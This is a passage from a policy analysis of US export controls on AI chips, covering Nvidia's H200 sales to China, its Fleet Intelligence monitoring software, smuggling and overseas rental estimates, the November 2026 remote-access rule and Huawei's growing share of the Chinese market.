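| Stock waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Deliveries to each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

Chinese internet companies found the H200's price attractive, ServerNews reports. Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 for each chip, or 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. An H20 module had cost 1.2 million yuan, so a buyer would get about six times the performance for 25% more. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it.

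Beijing was more hesitant. Chinese officials held emergency meetings in December 2025 but had not approved any H200 purchases by the end of the year. The United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but they also needed Beijing's permission to import it. In July 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies they could get limited quantities for training models. The government wanted them to give priority to Chinese chips for running models.

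Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia did not disclose how much of that revenue came from the H200, but if all of it did, at $27,000 each, it sold about 89,000 H200s. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so that quarter's sales probably did not include most of them.

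The companies that bought licensed chips accepted the American conditions, which supports the argument that the chips provide leverage over companies. Grey-market prices suggest that these buyers would have accepted more burdensome conditions. By the end of October, according to CNA, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s. This was about three times the price a year earlier and four times what Nvidia had planned to charge for a module of eight. The server price also covers parts other than the AI chips, and buyers may not have paid the asking price. But a company willing to pay three times Nvidia's price for an H200 would still buy it at Nvidia's price if the conditions removed up to 67% (1 − 1/3) of the chip's value to the company.

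The grey-market price partly reflects how few chips Beijing let in, so it is a poor measure of the H200's performance lead. It is what the most eager buyers might pay when they cannot get enough chips of any kind. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined sticker price of more than $35 billion. The shortage probably explains part of that order too, and Chinese companies evidently want Nvidia chips even when they are far from the best.

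### Why Beijing held the chips back

Three common explanations for China's reluctance are fear of foreign control, industrial policy, and the modest lead of the chips on offer. If fear of control was decisive, adding location verification would make the chips harder to sell. If industrial policy was decisive, removing every condition might not have helped. If the chips' lead was too small, a better chip might have sold even with more conditions.

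The questions about the H20 are the main evidence that the Chinese government feared control through the chips. Nvidia's location software caused similar concern, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reported that it was drawing scrutiny in Beijing before its release. However, fear of control does not explain the government's handling of the H200 very well. If the government believed the chips contained back doors, it would presumably have kept them away from its leading AI developers, but it let those companies have some for training their models.

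A fear of being cut off would explain keeping foreign chips out of everyday services better than a fear of spying would. If Nvidia's chips stopped working, a company that used them for training would lose time on its next model, but one that used them to serve customers might have to shut down its products.

The evidence for industrial policy is stronger. One proposal that Chinese officials considered would have required companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. Such a quota would guarantee orders for Huawei, but it would not remove any back door from an Nvidia chip. Business Standard also reports a concern that imports could slow the domestic industry's progress. A year before Nvidia's sales ended, Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) says the ban was meant to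 support domestic suppliers. It applies to foreign chips with or without governance features.

The modest lead of the H200 probably mattered too, because it made industrial policy cheaper. Let d be the value that a government places on giving an order to its own chipmakers, measured in the same units as L. The government then allows the purchase only when

(1 − b) × L > 1 + d

Suppose the foreign chip has no governance burden. If L is 1.35, as DeepSeek's measurements suggested for Blackwell chips running a model, the government refuses whenever d is more than 0.35. If L is 3.4, as it is for Blackwell's arithmetic at Epoch AI's assumed prices, the government refuses only when d is more than 2.4. A government that sets d at 1 would therefore refuse the chips for running models but allow them for training, which depends more on arithmetic.

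This is roughly the line that Beijing reportedly drew for the H200, although the H200's lead is smaller than Blackwell's. The pattern suggests that performance still mattered to the government, because it made room for foreign chips in the work where Chinese ones were weakest. It does not prove that officials reasoned this way, since a fear of being cut off would lead to the same division.

Industrial policy and a wish not to depend on the United States therefore seem the best explanation. The terms of the January rule probably made little difference. A better chip might have changed the decision, but Washington never offered China a Blackwell, with or without location verification, so nobody knows how much governance Beijing would accept to get one.

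### Why the sales stopped

Nvidia itself stopped the H200 trade with China. On 17 November 2026, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips there and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The timing of the halt suggests that Nvidia was responding to pressure in Washington rather than to a lack of customers, so the halt should not be counted as a case of Chinese buyers rejecting conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the Trump administration had moved the day before to tighten its rules on chips abroad, including those that Chinese companies use remotely. Huang, the loudest advocate of sales to China, had left the company the previous week, though the board later rehired him. Congress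 was also looking into whether Nvidia had done enough to prevent smuggling. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* quotes Dilin Wu, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, who thought that Nvidia wanted to "reassure regulators that compliance comes first".

By late 2026, Nvidia had so many other customers that it could give up its Chinese ones with little effect on its results. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, which had roughly doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. In April 2025, by contrast, the sudden stop to H20 sales had threatened a large write-off. Nvidia's lower dependence on Chinese sales makes a threat to withhold chips more believable, but Beijing had already shown that it was prepared to go without most of them.

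### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Companies that rent out Nvidia chips in other countries provide a more direct test of whether buyers accept governance features. Nvidia now requires some of its customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which does at least part of what supporters of location verification want.

The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. The program reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory traffic, faults and software versions, and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can view its chips by site on a dashboard and receive alerts when something goes wrong. Nvidia offers the service free to owners and operators of its data-centre chips, and to companies that rent them.

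Fleet Intelligence also attests Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, daily or on demand. It can monitor the older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but does not attest them, so it provides weaker evidence of which machine is sending the data.

The dashboard's site labels do not prove where a server is. According to Nvidia's documentation, the operator's own agent supplies them, so a dishonest operator could presumably supply a false one. Measuring how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers is a stronger check. In The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official compared this method's accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes it as enough to estimate the country. Nvidia has not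 said which of these methods it will rely on when the US government audits a customer.

The agent can read data but cannot change how a chip works. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could not switch off chips it discovered in China. The data might still help Nvidia work out how they got there. A smuggler could also remove the agent before moving the chips, and Nvidia would then see only that they had stopped reporting.

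The burden on an honest customer is therefore small. Fleet Intelligence is free, and some operators wanted it for their own purposes. Lambda, an American neocloud that tried it before its general release, praised its early warnings of hardware failures, though in a statement that Nvidia published. Customers still have to disclose information to Nvidia and, through audits, to the US government, and they may worry that more demanding features will follow. If buyers accept Fleet Intelligence, that would show that they tolerate light monitoring, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether they would accept chips that need a licence to run.

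### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping data centres running efficiently. At the time, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026, and its use remained optional.

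The first reported requirement came in early November, when new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its scarce chips. Participation remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not say whether existing partners would have to join.

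On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, so they could show American officials where their chips were. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* notes that this was the day before Huang was due to appear before congressional committees. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang described Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

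In a year, the same software had gone from a maintenance tool to an export-control tool. A neocloud that installed it to catch overheating chips now runs software that can help an American agency audit the company. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has misused the data, but a buyer might reasonably expect the next optional feature to become compulsory too. That expectation would raise b for every later feature, including harmless ones. SWIFT is a precedent for this kind of change.

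Nvidia reported more than 100,000 covered chips when it announced the new requirement, so that count cannot reflect the requirement's effect. Most of the customers with those chips had presumably joined by choice or to gain partner status. TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that Nvidia did not say how many chips the affected neoclouds own, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of those chips is already covered.

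It is also unclear what will happen to a company that refuses. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, and no timetable, according to TecnoAndroid (2026). Without a penalty or a deadline, neoclouds can put off the decision, so a lack of public refusals would be weak evidence that they had accepted the conditions. Better evidence would be the share of foreign neoclouds that have enrolled, how many of their chips report regularly, and whether any of them moved orders to another supplier.

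### Performance or scarcity

If most neoclouds do comply, the speed of Nvidia's chips will be only one possible reason. Another is that the chips are scarce and Nvidia decides who gets them first. A cloud company that declines to become a partner may still be able to buy the same chips later, so the benefit it gives up is earlier access.

A hypothetical example shows how much earlier delivery could be worth. Suppose the rent a company can charge for a given chip falls by 30% a year as newer chips arrive. If the company receives its chips six months late and uses them for the same number of years, it will earn about 16% less from them (1 − 0.7^0.5). To avoid the delay, it would accept conditions that reduced its earnings from the chips by up to about 16%, even though the chips are identical. Nvidia could quickly lose this leverage if it produced enough chips for everyone, regardless of its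 lead over Huawei.

Nvidia's treatment of other customers suggests that it can do without some of them. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers. When chips are scarce, a seller can drop one customer and sell the same chips to another.

A reported cap on Chinese customers may be a better test than Fleet Intelligence because it is a heavier condition. In November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies around the world to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business under new contracts. Nvidia's staff apparently passed this on verbally, and the company has not confirmed it. Suppose that a data-centre company earns 70% of its revenue from Chinese customers and cannot find others to replace them. The other 30% would have to make up at least 51% of its new total, so its revenue would fall to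 at most about 59% of the original. The company would accept the cap only if its best alternative would earn less than 59% as much as unrestricted Nvidia chips, which means that L in the acceptance condition would have to be at least 1.7. A company with few Chinese customers would lose nothing, so a high overall rate of acceptance could hide refusals by the companies that the cap affects most.

### Whether buyers abroad could turn to Huawei

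Huawei is hardly an option yet for most companies outside China. It lacks the capacity to meet demand even in China, so it supplies only limited volumes to what Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, called "some countries where demand is particularly strong". Tom's Hardware reports that he did not name the countries.

So few of Huawei's Ascend chips are for sale that a foreign neocloud would tolerate burdensome conditions from Nvidia even if the two companies' chips were equally good value. If buyers comply with Nvidia's requirements in 2026 or 2027, the reason could be a large performance lead, but it could also be the shortage of Ascends, even if Nvidia has no lead at all. Better evidence would come from what buyers do when they can order Ascends in quantity. Tom's Hardware doubts that many would choose them, because large Ascend systems use so much electricity, but there is hardly any market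 in which to test that prediction.

A buyer that chose Ascends to escape American conditions would be strong evidence against the argument. Malaysia briefly appeared to be such a buyer in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy Ascend chips in a national AI project, then withdrew the statement a day later. Days before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. If the warning influenced Malaysia, the United States was discouraging buyers from using the substitute as well as attaching conditions to its own chips. The acceptance condition leaves this out, since it assumes that buyers can use the ungoverned chip without facing American threats. The small number of Ascends abroad may therefore reflect legal risk as well as Huawei's limited output.

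### The Gulf deals

The clearest case of buyers giving something up is in the Gulf states. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations as it sought closer ties with American suppliers, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. Both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements.

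G42 accepted conditions much more demanding than location checks, since it had to give up an existing supplier. Supporters of leverage have this kind of bargain in mind, and G42 agreed to it when the American chips on offer were among the best in the world. By contrast, the best chip China could buy was an H200.

But G42 also received Microsoft's money and a partnership with a leading American company, much like the benefits that O'Keefe would add to make an agreement attractive. The governments of both countries have long-standing security ties with the United States, so they may have seen less danger of a cut-off than China would. And as with the foreign neoclouds, neither company could have obtained tens of thousands of comparable chips from Huawei. The deals show that a wealthy buyer will accept strict conditions for a large supply of leading chips, but not how much the chips' speed mattered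 compared with getting them at all.

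## Can old, smuggled or rented chips replace governed ones?

A buyer that cannot get Huawei's chips may still avoid governance features by keeping its old Nvidia chips, buying smuggled ones or renting computing power. The performance lead makes old chips a poor substitute, since they fall further behind with every new generation. It does much less to discourage smuggling and renting, because a smuggled or rented chip can be the same model as the governed one.

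### How old chips fall behind

Apart from software improvements, a legacy chip never gets faster. A buyer choosing between one H100 and one governed chip at the same price would tolerate a burden of at most 60% on the B300 (about 2.5 H100-equivalents) and 89% on Rubin (about 9). Huawei's progress may reduce leverage over its customers, but leverage over someone who relies on old chips grows as long as Nvidia keeps improving its new ones.

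Most owners of old chips can keep running them and buy governed chips for new work. They have already paid for the old chips, so they will keep using them while the work earns more than the electricity, space and repairs cost. A data-centre company has to choose between old and governed chips only when something else is short, such as power. If Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, as Nvidia claims, a company with a fixed electricity supply that kept its Blackwells instead of switching to Rubin would give up 81% of the work it could be doing.

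According to IFP, developers have kept using past generations of chips to train leading models for roughly four years. If that pattern holds, the first H100s will reach the end of their use in leading training runs in 2026, and the first Blackwells in late 2028. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips such as the H100. Both Hopper and Blackwell chips could still run smaller models after they are no longer used for leading training runs.

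How long the hardware itself lasts is less certain. Epoch AI calls the exact figures controversial and does not subtract retired chips from its count of the world's stock. This makes little difference to the total, because sales have grown so fast that most of the stock was sold in the last two years. Failures would matter more to a buyer that refused all governed chips, since it could replace a broken chip only with another old one.

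### How quickly new chips dilute the old stock

If every Nvidia chip sold from January 2027 had governance features, the stock of ungoverned chips at that point would be about 43 million H100-equivalents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will add about 23 million in 2026.

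Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If growth is steady between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia would produce about 48 million in 2027. The example assumes output stays at 100 million a year after 2028, and it leaves out retirements and other chipmakers' sales from 2026 onwards.

| | Features start in January 2027 | Features start in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned stock at the start | 43 million | 91 million |
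| Ungoverned share after one year | 47% | 48% |
| Ungoverned share after two years | 23% | 31% |
| Ungoverned share after three years | 15% | 23% |

Starting governance a year later adds 48 million H100-equivalents to the ungoverned stock, more than the total sold up to the end of 2026. The ungoverned share one year after the start hardly changes, because each year's output is about as large as all earlier output combined. But at the end of 2029, ungoverned chips would make up 31% of the total with the later start, compared with 15% with the earlier one.

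Wear would make the old chips' share fall slightly faster. If a tenth of them wore out each year, the 43 million would shrink to 31 million in three years, and their share would be 11% instead of 15%. Faster growth in new computing power would reduce the share more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and every maker's new chips had the features, the ungoverned share would fall to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

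A small share can still be a lot of computing power. At the end of 2025 xAI, a leading American AI developer, had about 660,000 H100-equivalents, so 43 million would be enough for about 65 companies of that size. As their share of computing power shrinks, old chips become a poor way to keep up with the leading developers, but they could still be used for a project that needs only today's computing power.

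A few companies also own most of the stock. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The US government can regulate these companies directly, whether or not they want its permission to buy more chips. The other 29%, or roughly 6 million H100-equivalents, is harder to regulate, though Nvidia's monitoring software can cover some of it. The large companies may also sell their old chips as they replace them, which would increase the second-hand supply for other buyers.

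### How many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers estimate smuggling from court cases and press investigations, then adjust for what those missed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power but only about 3% of the world's.

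Epoch AI reached this estimate by combining two calculations. The first starts with the publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales the result up for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for 10% to 80%. This gives 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, and gives 700,000. The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that the agreement only modestly supports either one.

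Other estimates are lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, and CNAS earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. They also shift with news. A single case raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

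That case became public in March 2026, when the US Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China (Axios, *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China, although they also allege that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI counts the case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, half of its total for all alleged cases.

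Another 111,000 come from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that it diverted none. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. The listing is an administrative decision and does not prove smuggling. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases together make up almost 90% of the alleged total, so the total would shrink considerably if either allegation turned out to be wrong.

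C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found much smaller amounts in customs and procurement records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.5% of the amount alleged in the Super Micro case. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named. The study is good evidence that restricted chips were still reaching China in early 2026, but it gives little indication of how many.

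### What a smuggled chip costs its buyer

A smuggled Blackwell is as fast as a lawful one. If the two cost the same, L would be 1 and a buyer would tolerate no governance burden. But smuggled chips usually cost more. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. In two cases it lists, chips worth about $180 million sold for $230 million (about 1.3 times as much), and chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million (about 2.1 times as much).

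Suppose the United States let Chinese companies buy governed Blackwells at the normal price. If smuggled ones cost 1.5 to 2 times as much, L would be 1.5 to 2 per dollar, and the largest burden a company would tolerate to buy lawfully would be 33% to 50%. Lawful buyers would also get Nvidia's support. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, though other engineers might be able to repair it. If the lack of support reduced the smuggled chips' value by a tenth, the largest tolerable burden would rise to between 40% and 55%.

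This leverage might not last once lawful chips were available. Smugglers can charge so much partly because their customers have no legal source, and they could cut their prices if one appeared. Epoch AI observes that grey-market demand appeared to fall when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025. That suggests some customers would rather buy lawfully, but it also means the premium on smuggled chips would probably shrink.

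The people who move the chips bear most of the risk of seizure. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so buyers there have little reason to fear losing them after they arrive. Stricter enforcement elsewhere could still raise the price, because smugglers would charge more for the risk. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* reports that the Commerce Department's penalties and forfeitures for technology smuggling came to nearly $420 million in a year, but $252 million of that came from Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment, and $95 million from Cadence, which makes chip-design software. The remaining $73 million or so is small compared with the billions that smugglers have allegedly handled.

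Today's smuggling shows that some chips get past the export ban, but it isn't evidence that Chinese developers would refuse governance features, since Washington has never offered them a Blackwell chip with those features.

### Performance without possession

Renting may already give Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does. The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates, in H100-equivalents, of where China's computing power comes from.

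| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Lawful purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The rental figure is the least certain because cloud companies do not publish how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. King gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the truth is probably near the bottom. The lower figure comes from reports of what Chinese companies were renting, and the upper one is roughly all the capacity that cloud companies had available to rent commercially.

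Some rental deals are large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is roughly 37,500 H100-equivalents, at about 2.5 per B200. Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power in new Southeast Asian data centres on five- to seven-year contracts.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Training mainly needs fast links between the chips, which can all be in the same foreign data centre. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the larger difficulty is probably that the rented chips are spread over many sites, so no company can use all of them for one run.

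Location checks do not stop renting, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is. The owner bears the governance burden, which reaches the renter only through any costs added to the rent. But the owner needs fast chips to attract customers, so a government can use the performance lead to impose conditions on whom the data centre serves.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced AI chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. A rule from October 2023 had barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters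 in China, but it did not say whether that included chips for rent. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule did include them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies that believed they were renting lawfully.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s but only about one rack of Rubins. Tencent's arrangement in Japan would be about 50 times the limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could apparently rent smaller amounts at separate sites. These smaller amounts might be enough to run models for customers, but not to train a leading model.

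The rule changes the position of data centres in several other ways:

- It can apply to chips that a data centre already has. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner needs permission if it later starts to use them for a restricted customer.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA. If the rule took effect on 19 November as planned, they have until mid-February 2027.
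- The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a data centre will not share information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report every month.

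The exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people in online shops and on social media, could let a company like ByteDance keep renting chips for part of its business. Someone would then have to check that it was not using them to train language models. Attestation might help with that, but it cannot show who owns the company paying for the chips.

The most important change for leverage is that the rule covers old chips as well as new ones. A law can impose conditions on a Hopper chip that a foreign data centre bought in 2023, while a feature built into next year's chips cannot. But BIS can punish a foreign data centre most easily by cutting off its future supply of chips, so the rule works best on companies that still want to buy American chips.

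The legal basis of the remote-access rule is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. Congress may settle the question. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version of the AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban Chinese companies' remote access to the most advanced chips. In the meantime, the rule's effect will depend on how often BIS grants licences and whether it can check data centres' records.

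### Which substitute weakens the argument most

For now, renting weakens the argument more than old or smuggled chips do. It gives Chinese developers the newest chips at full speed, and it may supply more computing power than any other source they have. On-chip features cannot prevent it. But renting could become a much smaller problem within a year if BIS enforces the November rule well, because data centres that depend on American chips have a strong reason to comply.

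Smugglers can supply each new generation of chips, so smuggled chips need not fall further behind governed ones over time. But smugglers have moved only a small share of the world's stock of AI chips, and they charge more than Nvidia does. Smuggling would matter much less if future chips needed a licence to run and their new owners could not remove that requirement.

A buyer that wants to compete with the leading AI developers cannot rely on old chips for long, because they fall behind within a few years. Old chips are a larger problem for a government that wants to know about every substantial AI project, and each year's delay in adding governance features to new chips roughly doubles the number of chips it cannot monitor.

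Outside China, Chinese chips matter less than old Nvidia chips as substitutes for governed chips, because hardly anyone can get them in quantity. Inside China, ChinaTalk estimates that they already supply about twice as much computing power as smuggled chips do. Neither a location check nor the remote-access rule affects them.

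## Does using the lead as leverage wear it away?

American export bans have brought customers and better software to Huawei. The bans have probably added little to its output so far, because Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make. Governance features on chips that stay on sale should drive away far fewer buyers than a ban does, but there is hardly any direct evidence about such features.

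### Huang's objection

According to this objection, a supplier that uses its lead as leverage eventually loses that lead. Buyers who cannot get Western chips, or who dislike the conditions, turn to Huawei. Huawei then earns more, learns from its new customers and improves its products until Western suppliers no longer have a lead to use as leverage.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. In his statement to House committees on 1 December 2026 (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*), he warned that restrictions on American suppliers could give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale". Huawei could then develop competing standards and spread Chinese influence abroad. He compared the danger to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead.

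Huang also argued that the US government has more say over who gets the most advanced technology when American technology is the global standard. By that reasoning, if the US lost a customer, Washington could no longer attach conditions to that customer's chips, and the customer's orders would help pay for a substitute that other buyers could turn to. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to that of a drug dealer who first hooks a customer and then has power over him.

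Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but others make it too. Members of the Trump administration have backed Huang, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). McGuire writes that the administration approved H200 sales partly because it feared Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, which would make the export controls less effective. BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" even when it announced new limits on remote access in November 2026. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is building the rival it fears.

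### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Supporters of the objection can point to a collapse in Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market. Most of the figures below are Bernstein's, as reported by the Los Angeles Times and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the export bans | about 95% | no figure | Huang's own account |
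| 2024 | 66% | no figure | Bernstein's estimate |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | Bernstein's estimate |
| 2026 | about 8% | about 50% | Bernstein's forecast |

Nvidia has probably done somewhat better in 2026 than the forecast, although Huang said earlier in the year that its share had "dropped to zero". Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year. If that is half the market, the whole market is worth about $24 billion, and Nvidia sold 10% of that, $2.4 billion of licensed chips, in one quarter. Chinese companies have also reportedly ordered $35 billion worth of RTX Pro 5500s. If Nvidia filled that order, the sale would be larger than the entire market on this estimate.

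The figures presumably cover only lawful sales in China, so they exaggerate how far Chinese developers have moved away from Nvidia. ChinaTalk estimated that these developers rent more computing power abroad than Chinese chipmakers have supplied. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips, compared with the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

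Nor do the shares show what buyers preferred, because both governments limited what they could buy.

### More money for Huawei

Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the forecast is based on orders already received from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

The money can pay for research, and a protected market makes it safer to build factories. A new factory takes years to pay for itself, and investors would hesitate if its customers might go back to Nvidia as soon as Washington allowed it. Huawei is adding two factories of its own. SMIC aims to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

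Nvidia and its suppliers have far more to spend than Huawei. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for all of 2026 is about a tenth of Nvidia's total revenue for one quarter of that year. The companies that make Nvidia's memory will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's income could grow quickly for several years and still not match this spending.

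### How customers improve Huawei's software

Software gets better as people use it. When a developer moves a model to Ascend chips and finds that an operation is slow or doesn't work, Huawei's engineers fix the fault in its CANN software, which also helps later customers. Huawei also learns what kinds of model its next chip will have to run. As CANN improves, more developers try it and find more faults.

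Nvidia built up CUDA in much the same way. It first offered CUDA for gaming cards that many people already owned, charged nothing for it, and helped researchers rewrite their programs, as McMahon describes. By 2012, researchers were using it to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped set off the modern AI boom.

Export bans can speed up this cycle for Huawei. Epoch AI points out that Chinese developers short of computing power have a strong reason to tune their models closely to whatever chips they have.

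DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, is the clearest example. DeepSeek let Huawei tune its software for the model before the release but did not offer Nvidia or AMD the same access. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services were running V4 within hours of its release, and the price of Huawei's 950PR chip reportedly rose by about 20% because of demand. But DeepSeek published V4 in standard formats, and it worked on Nvidia's chips from the first day, so users were not tied to Huawei.

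Huawei still has few active developers. Tom's Hardware puts the number of developers for its CANN software at more than four million, but The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that Huawei's own chairman counted 5,270 active each month. The larger number presumably includes everyone who ever registered, so the monthly count better indicates how many people are finding faults in the software.

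The cycle has also gone further in running models than in training them, for which leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. Open file formats make this split easier, because a developer can train a model on Nvidia's chips and then convert it to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei then learns little about training, where Nvidia's lead is largest.

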